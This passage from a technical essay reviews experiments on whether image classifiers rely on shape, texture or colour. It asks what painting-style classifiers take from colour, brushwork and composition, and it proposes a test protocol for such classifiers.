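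Overall ratings by people would not reveal this problem. In *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* (2026), participants compared restyled pictures. In 18,747 cases, their judgements of style and content favoured different pictures, and their overall preference matched their judgement of style in 80.3% of these. Styles also transferred unevenly. In some of the lowest-rated pictures, Rembrandt's style made the scene unrecognisable, while Hokusai's was barely visible.

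Applying a style may also bring in the subjects usually painted in it. *CLeaR* (2026), a study of 73 styles, found that Impressionism was fairly easy to separate from its content, but that Baroque, Rococo and Classicism were harder because they involve complex figures, stories and symbols. A lily pond repainted in a Baroque style could therefore end up with traces of saints in it. Image generators have the same problem. Somepalli and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 sometimes failed to depict the requested subject when it was too different from an artist's usual ones. When prompted only for a painting in the style of Gustav Klimt, it produced *The Kiss* every time.

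Research on style transfer has come close to such a test. *Rethinking Style Transfer* (2021) evaluated a method that builds pictures from individual brushstrokes in eight styles. It used Sanakoyeu and colleagues' measure, which is the share of restyled photographs that an artist classifier assigns to the intended painter.

| Pictures | Assigned to the intended artist |
|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 0.2% |
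| Photographs restyled with Gram matrices | 38.9% |
| Photographs restyled stroke by stroke | 58.8% |
| Real paintings | 68.7% |

The stroke-by-stroke pictures score within ten points of real paintings, although their scenes come from photographs. For these artists, style apparently accounts for most of the network's accuracy. The result depends heavily on which artists are chosen, however, since the Gram-matrix method scored only 14.7% with Sanakoyeu and colleagues' 18 artists. People were also harder to fool than the network, accepting only 26.8% of the stroke-by-stroke crops when asked to pick out those from real paintings.

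These experiments only partly test a conflict between subject matter and style, because a photograph of a street gives the classifier little reason to name any painter other than the one whose style was applied. A fuller test would restyle Monet's lily ponds in the manner of Rembrandt and count how often the classifier answers "Monet" and how often it answers "Rembrandt".

A few real paintings contain this conflict. In 1889 and 1890 Vincent van Gogh painted a series of copies after the Realist Jean-François Millet, keeping Millet's sowers and reapers but using his own colours and brushstrokes. The copies have no artefacts from style transfer, but there are too few for reliable statistics, and a researcher would have to remove them from the training set before testing a classifier on them. A classifier that labelled them Realist would be following Millet's subjects, or perhaps his compositions,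 which van Gogh also copied.

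## How much accuracy is lost when one kind of information is removed?

A conflict test shows which cue has more influence when two indicate different labels, but a network that relies more on texture in that test may still classify ordinary photographs correctly without it. Suppose a network adds 2 points to a label if the outline matches it and 3 points if the surface does. It will label a cat with elephant skin an elephant, by 3 points to 2. If an experimenter smooths away the fur in an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline still gives "cat" 2 points and no other label has any, so the answer stays correct.

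Suppression tests measure the need, which researchers call reliance. They weaken one kind of information in ordinary pictures and compare the network's accuracy before and after:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{altered}}}{A_{\text{original}}}$$

A network that names 90 of 100 photographs correctly, and 72 of them after the alteration, has a relative accuracy of 0.8.

Real networks can also differ in their preference for shape without differing much in how heavily they rely on it. *The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) compared several versions of ResNet-34. A version trained partly on repainted photographs had a shape bias of 0.43 on the conflict test, about twice that of the standard version (0.21). But the two networks lost similar amounts of accuracy when photographs were cut into squares and shuffled, which breaks up an object's shape. Kihara and colleagues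 treat the two kinds of test as complementary.

### Shuffling, smoothing and greyscale

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert and colleagues used suppression to re-examine the claim that convolutional networks rely mainly on texture. They suspected that the conflict pictures favoured texture because style transfer spreads the elephant skin over the background as well as the cat. They also thought the original experiment might have steered people towards shape, since participants answered by clicking icons that showed outlines.

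They selected 800 photographs, 50 in each of 16 broad categories such as dog, bottle and airplane, and altered each one in four ways:

- To suppress global shape, they cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares. Each square is about 75 pixels wide, so an ear or a wheel may survive whole.
- To suppress local shape, they shuffled a 6-by-6 grid, whose squares are about 37 pixels wide. This cuts through many of the parts as well.
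- To suppress texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours and gives most weight to those of similar colour. Fur becomes flat, while strong outlines stay fairly sharp.
- To suppress colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people saw the pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose from a list of category names. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The networks classified the same pictures, and an answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5.

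| Relative accuracy | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet, also convolutional | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
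| CLIP, a transformer trained with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of parts rather than the outline of the whole. The earlier conflict result might then reflect the bits of contour that style transfer carries over with the texture. Modern training raised the share that ResNet-50 kept without local shape from 28% to 62%, but it does not always prevent a large loss, since EfficientNet kept only 24%.

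Some details of the experiment affect the size of these figures. Shuffling 36 squares destroys the global shape too, so the 28% is what remains after losing both kinds of shape. The probability threshold also lowers it. When Burgert and colleagues simply took the network's top category, the figure rose to 36%, still far below the others. (One of their tables gives the main figures as plain accuracies. If that is correct, the relative accuracies of the standard ResNet-50 are up to four points higher, in the same order.)

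The choice of photographs matters more. Burgert and colleagues mostly picked those that a pretrained ResNet-50 classified most confidently, and such clear pictures probably contain several cues, any one of which is enough to identify the object. When they tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average relative accuracy was only 62% without texture and 24% without local shape. Texture therefore matters much more for fine distinctions than the results for the 16 categories suggest. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. The exceptions included zebras, corn and stone walls.

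A network can use one cue to make up for the loss of another, as in the hypothetical network above, so Burgert and colleagues also removed cues in pairs. They used networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on other collections of photographs. The networks did best when only shape remained, worse when only texture remained, and very badly when only colour remained.

### Medical and satellite images

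Burgert and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 from scratch on five medical and five satellite collections. The collections have different numbers of classes, so they corrected for guessing:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{altered}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

With ten equally common classes, guessing is right 10% of the time. A network whose accuracy falls from 90% to 20% keeps 20/90, or 22%, of its accuracy by the simple ratio, but only 10/80, or 12.5%, once the 10% expected from guessing is subtracted from both figures.

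Removing colour hurt most of the medical networks badly, as expected when a diagnosis depends on the colour of stained tissue or a mole. The exception was the one trained on chest X-rays, which have no colour. The satellite networks lost more from smoothing than the other networks, and less from shuffling than networks trained on ordinary photographs. A field or a housing estate looks much the same after the squares of its image are shuffled. The information a network relies on therefore depends heavily on what distinguishes its classes, so a network trained to name styles may not rely on the same information as one trained to name dogs.

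When Burgert and colleagues started the satellite networks from ImageNet weights instead of random ones, the networks became slightly more dependent on shape (up to 7% more loss from shuffling) and less dependent on texture and colour (up to 20% less loss). The general pattern stayed the same. This is direct evidence that pretraining on photographs of objects can affect what a network uses after fine-tuning, though the shift was towards shape, which is not the same as subject matter. The medical collections showed no consistent shift.

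*Revisiting the Shape-Bias of Deep Learning for Dermoscopic Skin Lesion Classification* (Lucieri, Schmeisser and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study, complicates the medical result. Lucieri and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 on each kind of altered picture. They isolated colour by scrambling the positions of all the pixels, and shape by keeping only the lesion's silhouette. Colour was the most useful single cue, but removing it while keeping the other two reduced accuracy less than this would suggest. They think that shape and texture may combine into stronger features than either forms with colour. Shape was more useful than texture in one collection of images and less useful in another, so "medical images" may be too broad a category for a single answer.

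### Are the losses comparable?

Burgert and colleagues provide evidence that shuffling and smoothing are not equally severe, so the ResNet-50's 28% and 80% may not be directly comparable. They measured how much of a picture's fine variation (texture) and edge structure (shape) survives each alteration, where 1 means no loss.

| Alteration | Texture remaining | Shape remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid | 1.00 | 0.18 |
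| Rotating each square in place | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |

Shuffling removed 82% of the measured shape, while the bilateral filter removed only 48% of the measured texture. Some of the gap between the two accuracy losses is therefore expected, whatever the network relies on. The texture scores are capped at 1, so they can't show whether shuffling adds fine detail along the cuts.

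Equal scores would not settle the question either, because half the texture in a picture may be more or less useful for identifying its category than half the edges. A July 2026 reply to Burgert and colleagues proposed measuring this directly with a Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), which estimates how much harder the categories are to tell apart after an alteration.

The calculation starts by describing every picture with handcrafted measurements based on wavelets, which record how strongly brightness varies at different scales and in different directions. It uses the unaltered pictures to find the combinations of measurements that best separate the categories, and keeps these combinations fixed for the altered pictures. Take the simplest case, with one measurement $x$. If $m_c$ is the average for category $c$, which has $n_c$ pictures, and $m$ is the average for all of them, then the scatter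 between and within the categories is

$$S_B = \sum_c n_c (m_c - m)^2, \qquad S_W = \sum_c \sum_{i \in c} (x_i - m_c)^2$$

The ratio $J = S_B / S_W$ is high when the categories lie far apart and each is compact. The index compares this ratio in the altered condition with the ratio for clean pictures:

$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{cond}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

Suppose two clean pictures of dogs measure 1 and 3, and two of birds measure 7 and 9. The category averages are 2 and 8 and the overall average is 5, so $S_B = 4 \times 3^2 = 36$. Every picture is 1 away from its category's average, so $S_W = 4$ and $J_{\text{clean}} = 36/4 = 9$. After blurring, the dogs measure 2.5 and 4.5 and the birds 5.5 and 7.5. The category averages are now 1.5 from the overall average, so $S_B = 9$. $S_W$ is still 4, which gives $J_{\text{cond}} = 2.25$ and an SDI of $1 - 2.25/9 = 0.75$. An SDI of 0 would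 mean that the categories are as separable as before, and an SDI of 1 would mean that their averages coincide.

The researchers who proposed the index blurred pictures to suppress texture and used grid distortion to suppress shape. Grid distortion shifts the lines of a grid laid over the picture and stretches or squeezes what lies between them. They applied both alterations at many strengths, calculated the SDI for each, and compared five convolutional networks at strengths where the two had similar SDI values. All five, including a ResNet-50 and an EfficientNet, kept less accuracy after blurring than after distortion. This suggests that convolutional networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

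### What accounts for the reversal?

The matching may not be the main reason for the different result. The same researchers also reported accuracy at one typical setting of each alteration, without matching the damage. The ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy after blurring and 72% after distortion, and three of the other four convolutional networks also lost more from blurring. Most of the reversal therefore appeared even without the index. The choice of alterations seems to be at least as important as the matching.

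Blur alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Burgert and colleagues found much the same pattern when they replaced the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur, and shuffling with rotation of each square in place. That leaves grid distortion as the most likely source. Distortion bends a bicycle wheel into an uneven loop but leaves it in one piece, next to the frame. Shuffling cuts the wheel up and scatters the arcs. A network that relies on short, connected contours could recognize distorted images but fail on shuffled ones. Both findings could then be correct, and may seem to conflict only because "shape" is used for both broken and bent contours.

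Shuffling also creates false edges wherever two unrelated squares meet. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these edges by copying the borders between the shuffled squares, as lines two pixels wide, onto the unshuffled picture.

| Network | Grid | Borders only | Real shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 4 by 4 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 8 by 8 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
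| ResNet-50, modern training | 4 by 4 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 8 by 8 | 0.91 | 0.35 |

They correctly conclude that the borders alone don't explain the losses, but the borders do cause roughly half of the loss for the standard ResNet-50 on the finer grid and most of it for the modern one on the coarser grid. Some of that effect comes from the lines interrupting real contours rather than adding false edges. Even so, the 28% probably overstates how much the network depends on local shape.

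Blurring removes texture such as fur, but it also removes whiskers, spokes and the edges of small parts, and by Burgert and colleagues' measure it leaves only 66% of the shape. If a network loses accuracy after blurring, some of the loss may come from the missing contours. The bilateral filter removes less of the shape, but it leaves about half of the texture, so a network may appear not to need texture when enough remains for it to use.

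The index was meant to make such differences harmless by putting both alterations on one scale, but it reflects only the information that the wavelet measurements capture. Suppose they capture coarse patterns well but miss some of the fine detail that distinguishes a cat from a dog. Blurring would then destroy more category information than the index shows, and the experimenter would unknowingly compare a severe blur with a milder distortion. The networks would lose more accuracy from blurring even if they didn't especially rely on texture. If the bias ran in the other direction, the true effect of texture would be larger than reported. Repeating the comparison with a different set of measurements would help check for either bias.

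The two approaches also measure different things. If texture carries most of the information about a category, a network that uses all its information sensibly will lose a lot of accuracy when texture is removed, and in the ordinary sense it relies on texture. The plain loss includes this effect, so it is the right measure for finding out whether a classifier would still work without brushwork. Matching the damage removes this part of the effect and tests whether the network is more sensitive to one kind of information than that information's usefulness would explain. Finding out whether training has biased the classifier towards one kind of information requires something closer to this matched comparison.

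### Missing information or unfamiliar pictures?

Both sides of this dispute also face an older objection that a network may fail on altered pictures only because it was never trained on anything like them. To show how large this effect can be, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.5%, so most of the information needed to name the objects was still there.

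Training a network on one alteration doesn't necessarily help it with another. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained a ResNet-50 on photographs covered in black and white specks. It did no better than guessing on photographs with a different kind of random noise, although the two kinds look similar to people. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disturbances used in modern training resemble their suppression methods. So the modern ResNet-50 may have kept 62% of its accuracy after shuffling partly because it had been trained on similarly damaged pictures, not because it relied less on local shape.

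Hooker and colleagues recommend retraining on the altered pictures, but *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) points out that the retrained network is only a surrogate, and that conclusions about it may not hold for the original. For example, a painting classifier retrained on greyscale pictures would show how well style can be predicted without colour, but not whether the original classifier was using colour.

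Lucieri and colleagues kept the network's filters and retrained only its last layer on the altered pictures. Networks trained on ordinary lesion pictures had mostly failed when only one cue remained. With a new last layer, networks trained on one two-class collection classified fairly well from colour, texture or shape alone, while those trained on a smaller collection recovered only with colour. In the first case, the filters evidently encoded the information, even though the original last layer could not use it in isolation. Running a suppression test with and without a new last layer would help show whether a loss of accuracy comes from the features or from the way the network combines them.

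A test can also rearrange information instead of removing it. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to produce pairs of pictures made from the same 16 squares. The squares might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other, so only the arrangement can distinguish the two. A network scores only if it names both correctly, which would happen by chance in about 1% of pairs because there are nine categories. BagNet, a network restricted to small regions, did no better than chance, which suggests that the joins between squares don't reveal the category.

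Across 86 models, training on repainted photographs raised shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. Two transformers with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy scored 24% and 78%, so ordinary accuracy is a poor indicator of whether a model uses arrangement. For paintings, this score measures something closer to composition than shuffling or distortion tests do, although the arrangement in this test determines what the picture depicts.

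### Greyscale and object recognition

The two sides agree that removing colour does little harm to object recognition. In the experiments with the Semantic Degradation Index, greyscale caused the smallest loss in all ten networks tested. The five convolutional networks kept 91% of their accuracy on average and the five transformers kept 96%, close to Burgert and colleagues' figures. An earlier paper, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), also used 16 categories and found that greyscale reduced accuracy by 4.8% for three networks and 1.9% for people. Greyscale also avoids some problems of the other alterations because it creates no false edges and leaves every contour in place.

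Removing colour has a small effect partly because the categories are broad. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, Kihara and colleagues' standard ResNet-34 fell from 73.9% to 62.45%, a relative accuracy of about 85%. A dog is recognisable without colour, but colour may be what separates two species of bird. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (2020) found that networks trained from scratch did much worse on greyscale pictures of birds than on those of cats and dogs. Pretrained networks that were then fine-tuned depended less on colour. If the same holds for paintings, a style classifier built on an ImageNet network may make less use of colour than one trained on paintings alone.

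## What do painting classifiers take from colour, brushwork and composition?

Converting images to greyscale does little harm to object recognition, but it removes much of what identifies a landscape as Fauvist. Tests on photographs of objects are therefore weak evidence about style classifiers, so researchers have to repeat them on paintings.

### Colour

The usual way to test how much a classifier relies on colour is to convert pictures to greyscale. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) applies this test to CLIP, using works by human artists and AI-generated pictures. The average cosine similarity between CLIP's representations of a picture and of its greyscale copy was about 0.9 in both groups, where 1 would mean that the two representations point in the same direction. The study concludes that colour has a fairly limited role. This conclusion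 is hard to judge without knowing how similar CLIP's representations of two different paintings are. Even a small shift could also move a picture across the boundary between neighbouring styles.

Networks can identify artists with little colour information. In *Exploring the influence of scale on artist attribution*, van Noord and Postma (2015) trained convolutional networks on 58,630 Rijksmuseum prints, mostly black and white, by 210 artists. Their best network reached an average accuracy of 73.4% per artist. But a network trained on colour paintings may still use colour.

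Converting a painting to greyscale can also remove visible brushwork. An Impressionist may put orange and blue strokes of nearly equal lightness side by side, and greyscale merges them into one patch. If a classifier then fails, it may have relied on the brushwork.

The opposite test gives a classifier only colour. Karayev and colleagues divided colours into 784 bins (4 levels of lightness, 14 steps from green to red and 14 from blue to yellow) and counted the pixels in each. Scrambling a picture's pixels would leave these counts unchanged, so they contain no information about brushwork or composition. On photographs with 14 style labels, the colour counts reached a mean average precision of 0.288, compared with 0.132 for guessing and 0.579 for features from an object-trained convolutional network. Karayev and colleagues found this surprising, because many of the styles seemed to be mainly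 about colour. They didn't test the colour counts on their paintings, which would have shown how well colour alone predicts a painting's style label.

A palette swap keeps colour in the picture but makes it misleading. One simple method leaves the lightness of every pixel alone and shifts the other two colour values to match a second painting. If $a$ is a pixel's position between green and red, $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the average and spread of these values in the original, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are those of the second painting, then

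$$a' = \mu_t + \frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}(a - \mu_s)$$

Suppose that on a green-to-red scale, where negative values are green, a painting of a lily pond has an average of −20 and a spread of 10, and a Baroque interior has an average of +10 and a spread of 5. To match the pond's colours to the interior's, the researcher moves a leaf at −30, which is 10 below the pond's average, to 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 5, which is slightly red. The researcher does the same for blue and yellow, then checks whether the classifier still labels the pond "Impressionism".

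But reddish lily pads are odd in any style. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* found that networks did worse on objects in the wrong colours than on objects in greyscale. A style classifier might likewise fail because it no longer recognises the lilies. Exchanging palettes between two paintings of the same style and subject would show how much the swap alone hurts performance. The amounts of each colour also matter. For a survey of human viewers, *Color Through Time* (2026) generated abstract pictures that differed only in their colours, which came from five well-known paintings. It held two summary measures of the colour distribution constant, and a palette swap for classifiers could do the same.

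The main confound is that the colours in a digital image differ somewhat from those the painter chose. *Large-scale Classification of Fine-Art Paintings* (2015) warns that digitisation alters both colour and texture, and that colour also changes as a painting ages. Pigments fade and varnish yellows. A network could learn to associate brownish pictures with the Baroque, or the bluish cast of one museum's photographs with a particular painter, though the painter chose neither. The repeated digitisations that Liao and colleagues removed from WikiArt would make a good control. If the predicted label often changes between two photographs of the same canvas, a similar change after a palette swap is weak evidence that the network relies on the painter's colours.

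### Brushwork

Most style classifiers receive images with too few pixels to show brushwork. Shrinking an image of a canvas one metre wide to 224 pixels across makes each pixel cover 1,000/224 ≈ 4.5 millimetres. A stroke 3 millimetres wide is narrower than a pixel, so the network receives only the average of the stroke and its neighbours. A 20-millimetre stroke survives as a band four or five pixels across, but the ridges left by the bristles are lost. Van Noord and Postma compare resolution to viewing distance: ten pixels per millimetre is like looking at the work from 34 centimetres, and one pixel per millimetre is like looking from about 3.5 metres. By the same rule, the shrunken image is like looking at the canvas from about 15 metres.

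The filters that networks learn from such pictures are consistent with this loss of detail. Elgammal and colleagues found only one oriented edge filter, a horizontal one, in an AlexNet trained from scratch on WikiArt, whereas the same architecture learns many when trained on photographs. Filters that detect slanting strokes would also be oriented, so they seem to be missing too. But this may be because the network had too few paintings to learn clean filters.

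Van Noord and Postma measured what finer detail adds by training four networks, each on the prints at a different size. Each network learned from crops 224 pixels wide and classified a whole print by averaging its predictions across the print. In a second study, *Learning scale-variant and scale-invariant features for deep image classification* (van Noord and Postma, 2016), they blurred each picture before shrinking it and also averaged the predictions of all four networks. The second study reports precision (the share of prints assigned to an artist that are by that artist) and recall (the share of an artist's prints that the network finds), both averaged over the 210 artists.

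| Shorter side of the picture | 2015: accuracy | 2016: precision | 2016: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 pixels | 67.0% | 70.4% | 65.0% |
| 512 pixels | 73.4% | 75.7% | 69.7% |
| 1,024 pixels | 73.1% | 67.7% | 44.1% |
| 2,048 pixels | 72.9% | 62.0% | 38.5% |
| All four combined | – | 82.1% | 72.5% |

In the first study, average accuracy was almost the same at the three larger image sizes, but accuracy rose with resolution for 119 artists and fell for 82. Van Noord and Postma suspect that some artists have a distinctive composition or subject matter, which is easier to detect in a coarse picture. If so, a network that receives only coarse pictures will depend more on composition and subject, regardless of how training on objects has affected it.

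The second study suggests that coarse and fine pictures contain different information. The 512-pixel network improved most when combined with the 2,048-pixel one, although that was the worst of the four on its own. Combining all four scales raised precision by 6.4 points over the best single network, but recall by only 2.8. Averaging several networks often helps even when they all receive the same pictures, so four networks trained at one size would be a useful comparison.

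These crops can also include subject matter. A typical print in the collection is about 250 millimetres wide, so a 224-pixel crop at the finest scale covers about 27 millimetres, enough for a small figure. The marks in the crops are also printmakers' lines rather than brushstrokes.

Chen and Alves-Oliveira (2026), in *Patch-Based Spatial Authorship Attribution in Human–Robot Collaborative Paintings*, came closer to isolating brushwork. They scanned 15 abstract paintings, seven by one artist and eight by a robot arm, all made with the same type of canvas, acrylic paint and brushes. Their network labelled greyscale patches as human, robot or blank. Each patch was 300 pixels wide, or 6.35 millimetres of canvas at 1,200 dots per inch. In each round, they tested the network on a painting left out of training.

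| Method | Average accuracy on patches |
|---|---|
| Handcrafted texture measurements | 65.9% |
| Frozen ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 82.0% |
| Frozen DINOv2, trained without labels | 84.7% |
| Small convolutional network trained on the patches | 88.8% |

A majority vote over the patches gave the right answer for 13 of the 15 paintings. The patches had no colour, no recognisable objects and hardly any layout, so the networks must have used the handling of the paint or something close to it. The frozen ResNet-50's score is the most relevant to classifiers built on ImageNet, because it shows that features learned from photographs of objects can distinguish brushwork when the picture is sharp enough. Resizing may therefore hinder the recognition of brushwork more than object training does.

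The new network's lead over the frozen ones is less secure. Chen and Alves-Oliveira chose the version of the network that did best on the left-out painting and reported its accuracy on that same painting, which inflates the score. Accuracy also ranged from 69% to 99% across paintings. Telling a person's work from a robot's may be easier than telling two painters apart, although networks have also identified which student painted a picture of water lilies from the relief of the paint alone.

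Larger patches can include subject matter as well as brushwork. In *A deep learning perspective on Rubens' attribution*, Afifi, Kalimullin and colleagues (2025) wanted to identify Rubens's work from brushstrokes and surface texture. They cut paintings by Rubens and similar artists into tiles 512 pixels wide, at about 5 pixels per millimetre, so each tile covers about 10 centimetres of the painting and can hold a whole hand or face. In *Samson and Delilah*, the predictions of their five networks agreed most on the faces, hands and muscles and least on dark, uniform areas. That may reflect how Rubens painted flesh or how often he painted muscular bodies.

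Afifi and colleagues report about 85% accuracy on whole paintings, presumably 12 of the 14 in the test set. Nine of the 14 were by Rubens, so always answering "Rubens" would score 64%. With so few works, the 95% confidence interval for the reported accuracy runs from about 60% to 96%. The networks received one tile at a time, so they can't have used the symmetrical composition that Afifi and colleagues cite as one reason a van Dyck portrait was rejected.

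For brushwork, the main confound is the physical state of the surface. Afifi and colleagues attribute some of the uncertainty about *Samson and Delilah* to its cleaning and retouching during a restoration in 1982. *OmniArt* (2017) notes that analysing brushstrokes depends on the condition of the canvas and on pigment loss. If most of a painter's works passed through one restorer's studio, a network might learn to recognise the restorer. The sharpness and compression of the photographs can also mislead it. *Art Forgery Detection using Kolmogorov Arnold and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) includes one check for such photographic effects. Its models detected signs of the forger Wolfgang Beltracchi's work in a still life attributed to André Derain, and picked out similar areas in a higher-resolution image of the same painting. This makes it less likely that the result came from an artefact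 of one photograph, though it can't confirm who painted the picture.

### Composition

Most canvases are not square, so a standard network usually receives a distorted composition. Squeezing an image of a canvas two metres wide and one metre high into a square of 224 by 224 pixels halves the width of every shape relative to its height. A round halo becomes an upright oval, and a 45-degree diagonal steepens to 63 degrees. Wölfflin's closed form stresses verticals and horizontals, so this distortion pushes an open, diagonal composition towards a closed one.

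The alternatives have drawbacks too. Karayev and colleagues cropped their pictures to the central square, which here would remove 50 centimetres from each side. Adding blank borders preserves the composition but reveals the shape of the canvas, and a network could learn that upright canvases are often portraits. Van Noord and Postma's networks avoid the problem at the input by accepting pictures of any size, but they then average their predictions over the whole picture, so the arrangement of distant parts has little influence.

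Shuffling squares of each painting can test whether a classifier uses composition, since it keeps the colours and most of the strokes, but it also breaks up the subject. *Patch and Shuffle* (2025), which classifies the surface textures of cement-based materials, shuffles images to break up their subject and attributes its improved results partly to this. A style classifier that fails on a shuffled *Crucifixion* may therefore have relied on either the pyramid of figures or recognising a crucifixion.

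BagNet builds the loss of arrangement into the network itself. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, replaced most of ResNet-50's 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, so that no unit covers more than a small square of the picture. The network computes a list of numbers $h_i$ for each of $N$ squares, scores every square separately for each class $k$, and averages the scores:

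$$z_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_k \cdot h_i + b_k)$$

The order of the squares doesn't affect the sum. The right ImageNet label was among the top five for 87.6% of photographs when the squares were 33 pixels wide, and for 80.5% when they were 17 pixels wide, which is about as good as AlexNet. Recognising objects in photographs evidently requires little knowledge of how the objects' parts fit together.

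Brendel and Bethge also scrambled photographs with the Gram-matrix method, which lowered VGG-16's accuracy only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The method is designed to preserve the features of a VGG network, so another network's accuracy might have fallen further. Even so, VGG-16 combined little information from parts of a picture more than 30 pixels apart, though deeper networks combined more. If a painting classifier built on VGG-16 has the same limitation, it will be poorly equipped to use composition.

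Training a BagNet and an ordinary ResNet-50 on the same paintings would put an upper limit on how much composition contributes. If both classified styles equally well, the ResNet would be gaining little from features wider than the 33-pixel squares a BagNet uses. If the ResNet did better, the cause could be composition or large objects. The test would not isolate brushwork, because when a one-metre canvas is shrunk to 224 pixels, each square covers about 15 centimetres of it, which is enough to show small objects. Brendel and Bethge found that their networks identified the tench, a fish, by the fingers of the anglers holding it. A BagNet trained on paintings could similarly identify the Early Renaissance by its haloes rather than its brushwork.

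Mirroring is a gentler change, which preserves the subject, the colours and the size of every stroke and reverses only left and right. But networks trained on mirrored copies, such as Afifi and colleagues', have learned to classify both versions alike. A network whose classifications don't change under mirroring may still depend on depth, symmetry or the height of the horizon. Cropping can test for some of these. For example, a researcher can remove a strip of sky to raise the horizon's relative position, as long as they also remove equal strips elsewhere for comparison.

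A cleaner test would keep the subject whole and change only its arrangement. Doshi and colleagues made two objects from the same squares, and a researcher could adapt their method to show the same subject in two compositions. Perhaps three figures could stand in a row parallel to the picture surface in one version and along a receding diagonal in the other.

Composition is likely to help classifiers identify style. *Two-by-two ordinal patterns in art paintings* (2025) cites a finding by Lee and colleagues that landscape painters from 1600 to 1850 typically divided the canvas with one main horizontal division and a secondary vertical one, while twentieth-century painters preferred two horizontal divisions. Simple measures of composition did poorly on photographs, though. In Karayev and colleagues' test with 14 styles, a map of where viewers would probably look scored 0.152, barely above guessing,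 and a coarse description of the whole layout scored 0.220.

For paintings, the most direct evidence remains the moderate correlations that Elgammal and colleagues found between their networks' features and art historians' ratings of depth and of closed or open form. Subject matter may account for some of these correlations. In *Conducting Stylistic Analysis of Paintings through an Art-History Agent*, Walton and Harth (2026) divided the representations of a vision transformer trained on paintings and their descriptions into 1,000 recurring features. One of these corresponds to low horizons, billowing clouds and landscapes, and responds strongly to works by Albert Cuyp and Richard Wilson. It combines composition (the low horizon) with subject matter (the clouds), and the two are linked because a low horizon leaves more of the canvas for clouds. Walton and Harth's descriptions also favour form,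 because they had a language model give low scores to texts about iconography or narrative.

### A protocol for one classifier

The studies of paintings described here each test one or two properties, using different networks and pictures, so their results can't show which property matters most. The proposed protocol below would compare colour, brushwork and composition in a single classifier.

The researcher would start with 1,500 test paintings by painters absent from the training set, for example 100 portraits, 100 landscapes and 100 still lifes from each of five styles. The classifier should accept images of any shape at about two pixels per millimetre of canvas. It would then label each original painting and each altered version.

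| Property | Alteration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Greyscale, or a palette from another style | A second photograph of the same work, or a palette from the same style and subject |
| Brushwork | Smoothing of detail narrower than 10 millimetres on the canvas | Equal smoothing of areas without visible strokes |
| Composition | The same figures in a new arrangement, or shuffled squares | The original arrangement regenerated by the same program, or the borders of the squares drawn on the unshuffled picture |

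Art historians would name the style and subject of the same pictures given to the classifier, and no historian would see two versions of one painting. Suppose they correctly name the style of 80% of the originals and 76% of the greyscale copies, while the classifier's accuracy falls from 60% to 35%. Most of the evidence for style has survived, so the classifier depends on colour far more than the historians do. If the historians' accuracy instead falls to 45%, the alteration has probably destroyed the style. If they can no longer name the subject, the classifier's drop in accuracy isn't evidence about form alone.

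The alterations should also be equally severe, as the dispute over shuffling and blurring showed. One option is to choose strengths that lower the historians' scores by the same number of points. But historians may also rely heavily on brushwork, so the researcher should repeat the comparison with a measure of damage that doesn't depend on people.

With 1,500 paintings, the test could detect fairly small effects. If an alteration turns 15% of the labels from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 10 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2 points. For the 100 landscapes in one style, the margin is about 9 points. Both margins would be wider in practice, because several works by one painter are not independent.

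The researcher should remove colour, brushwork and composition in pairs as well as one at a time, because a classifier may rely on one when another is missing. It might lose 4 points of accuracy without colour, 5 without brushwork and 30 without both.

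## Do newer image models still favour content when they judge style?

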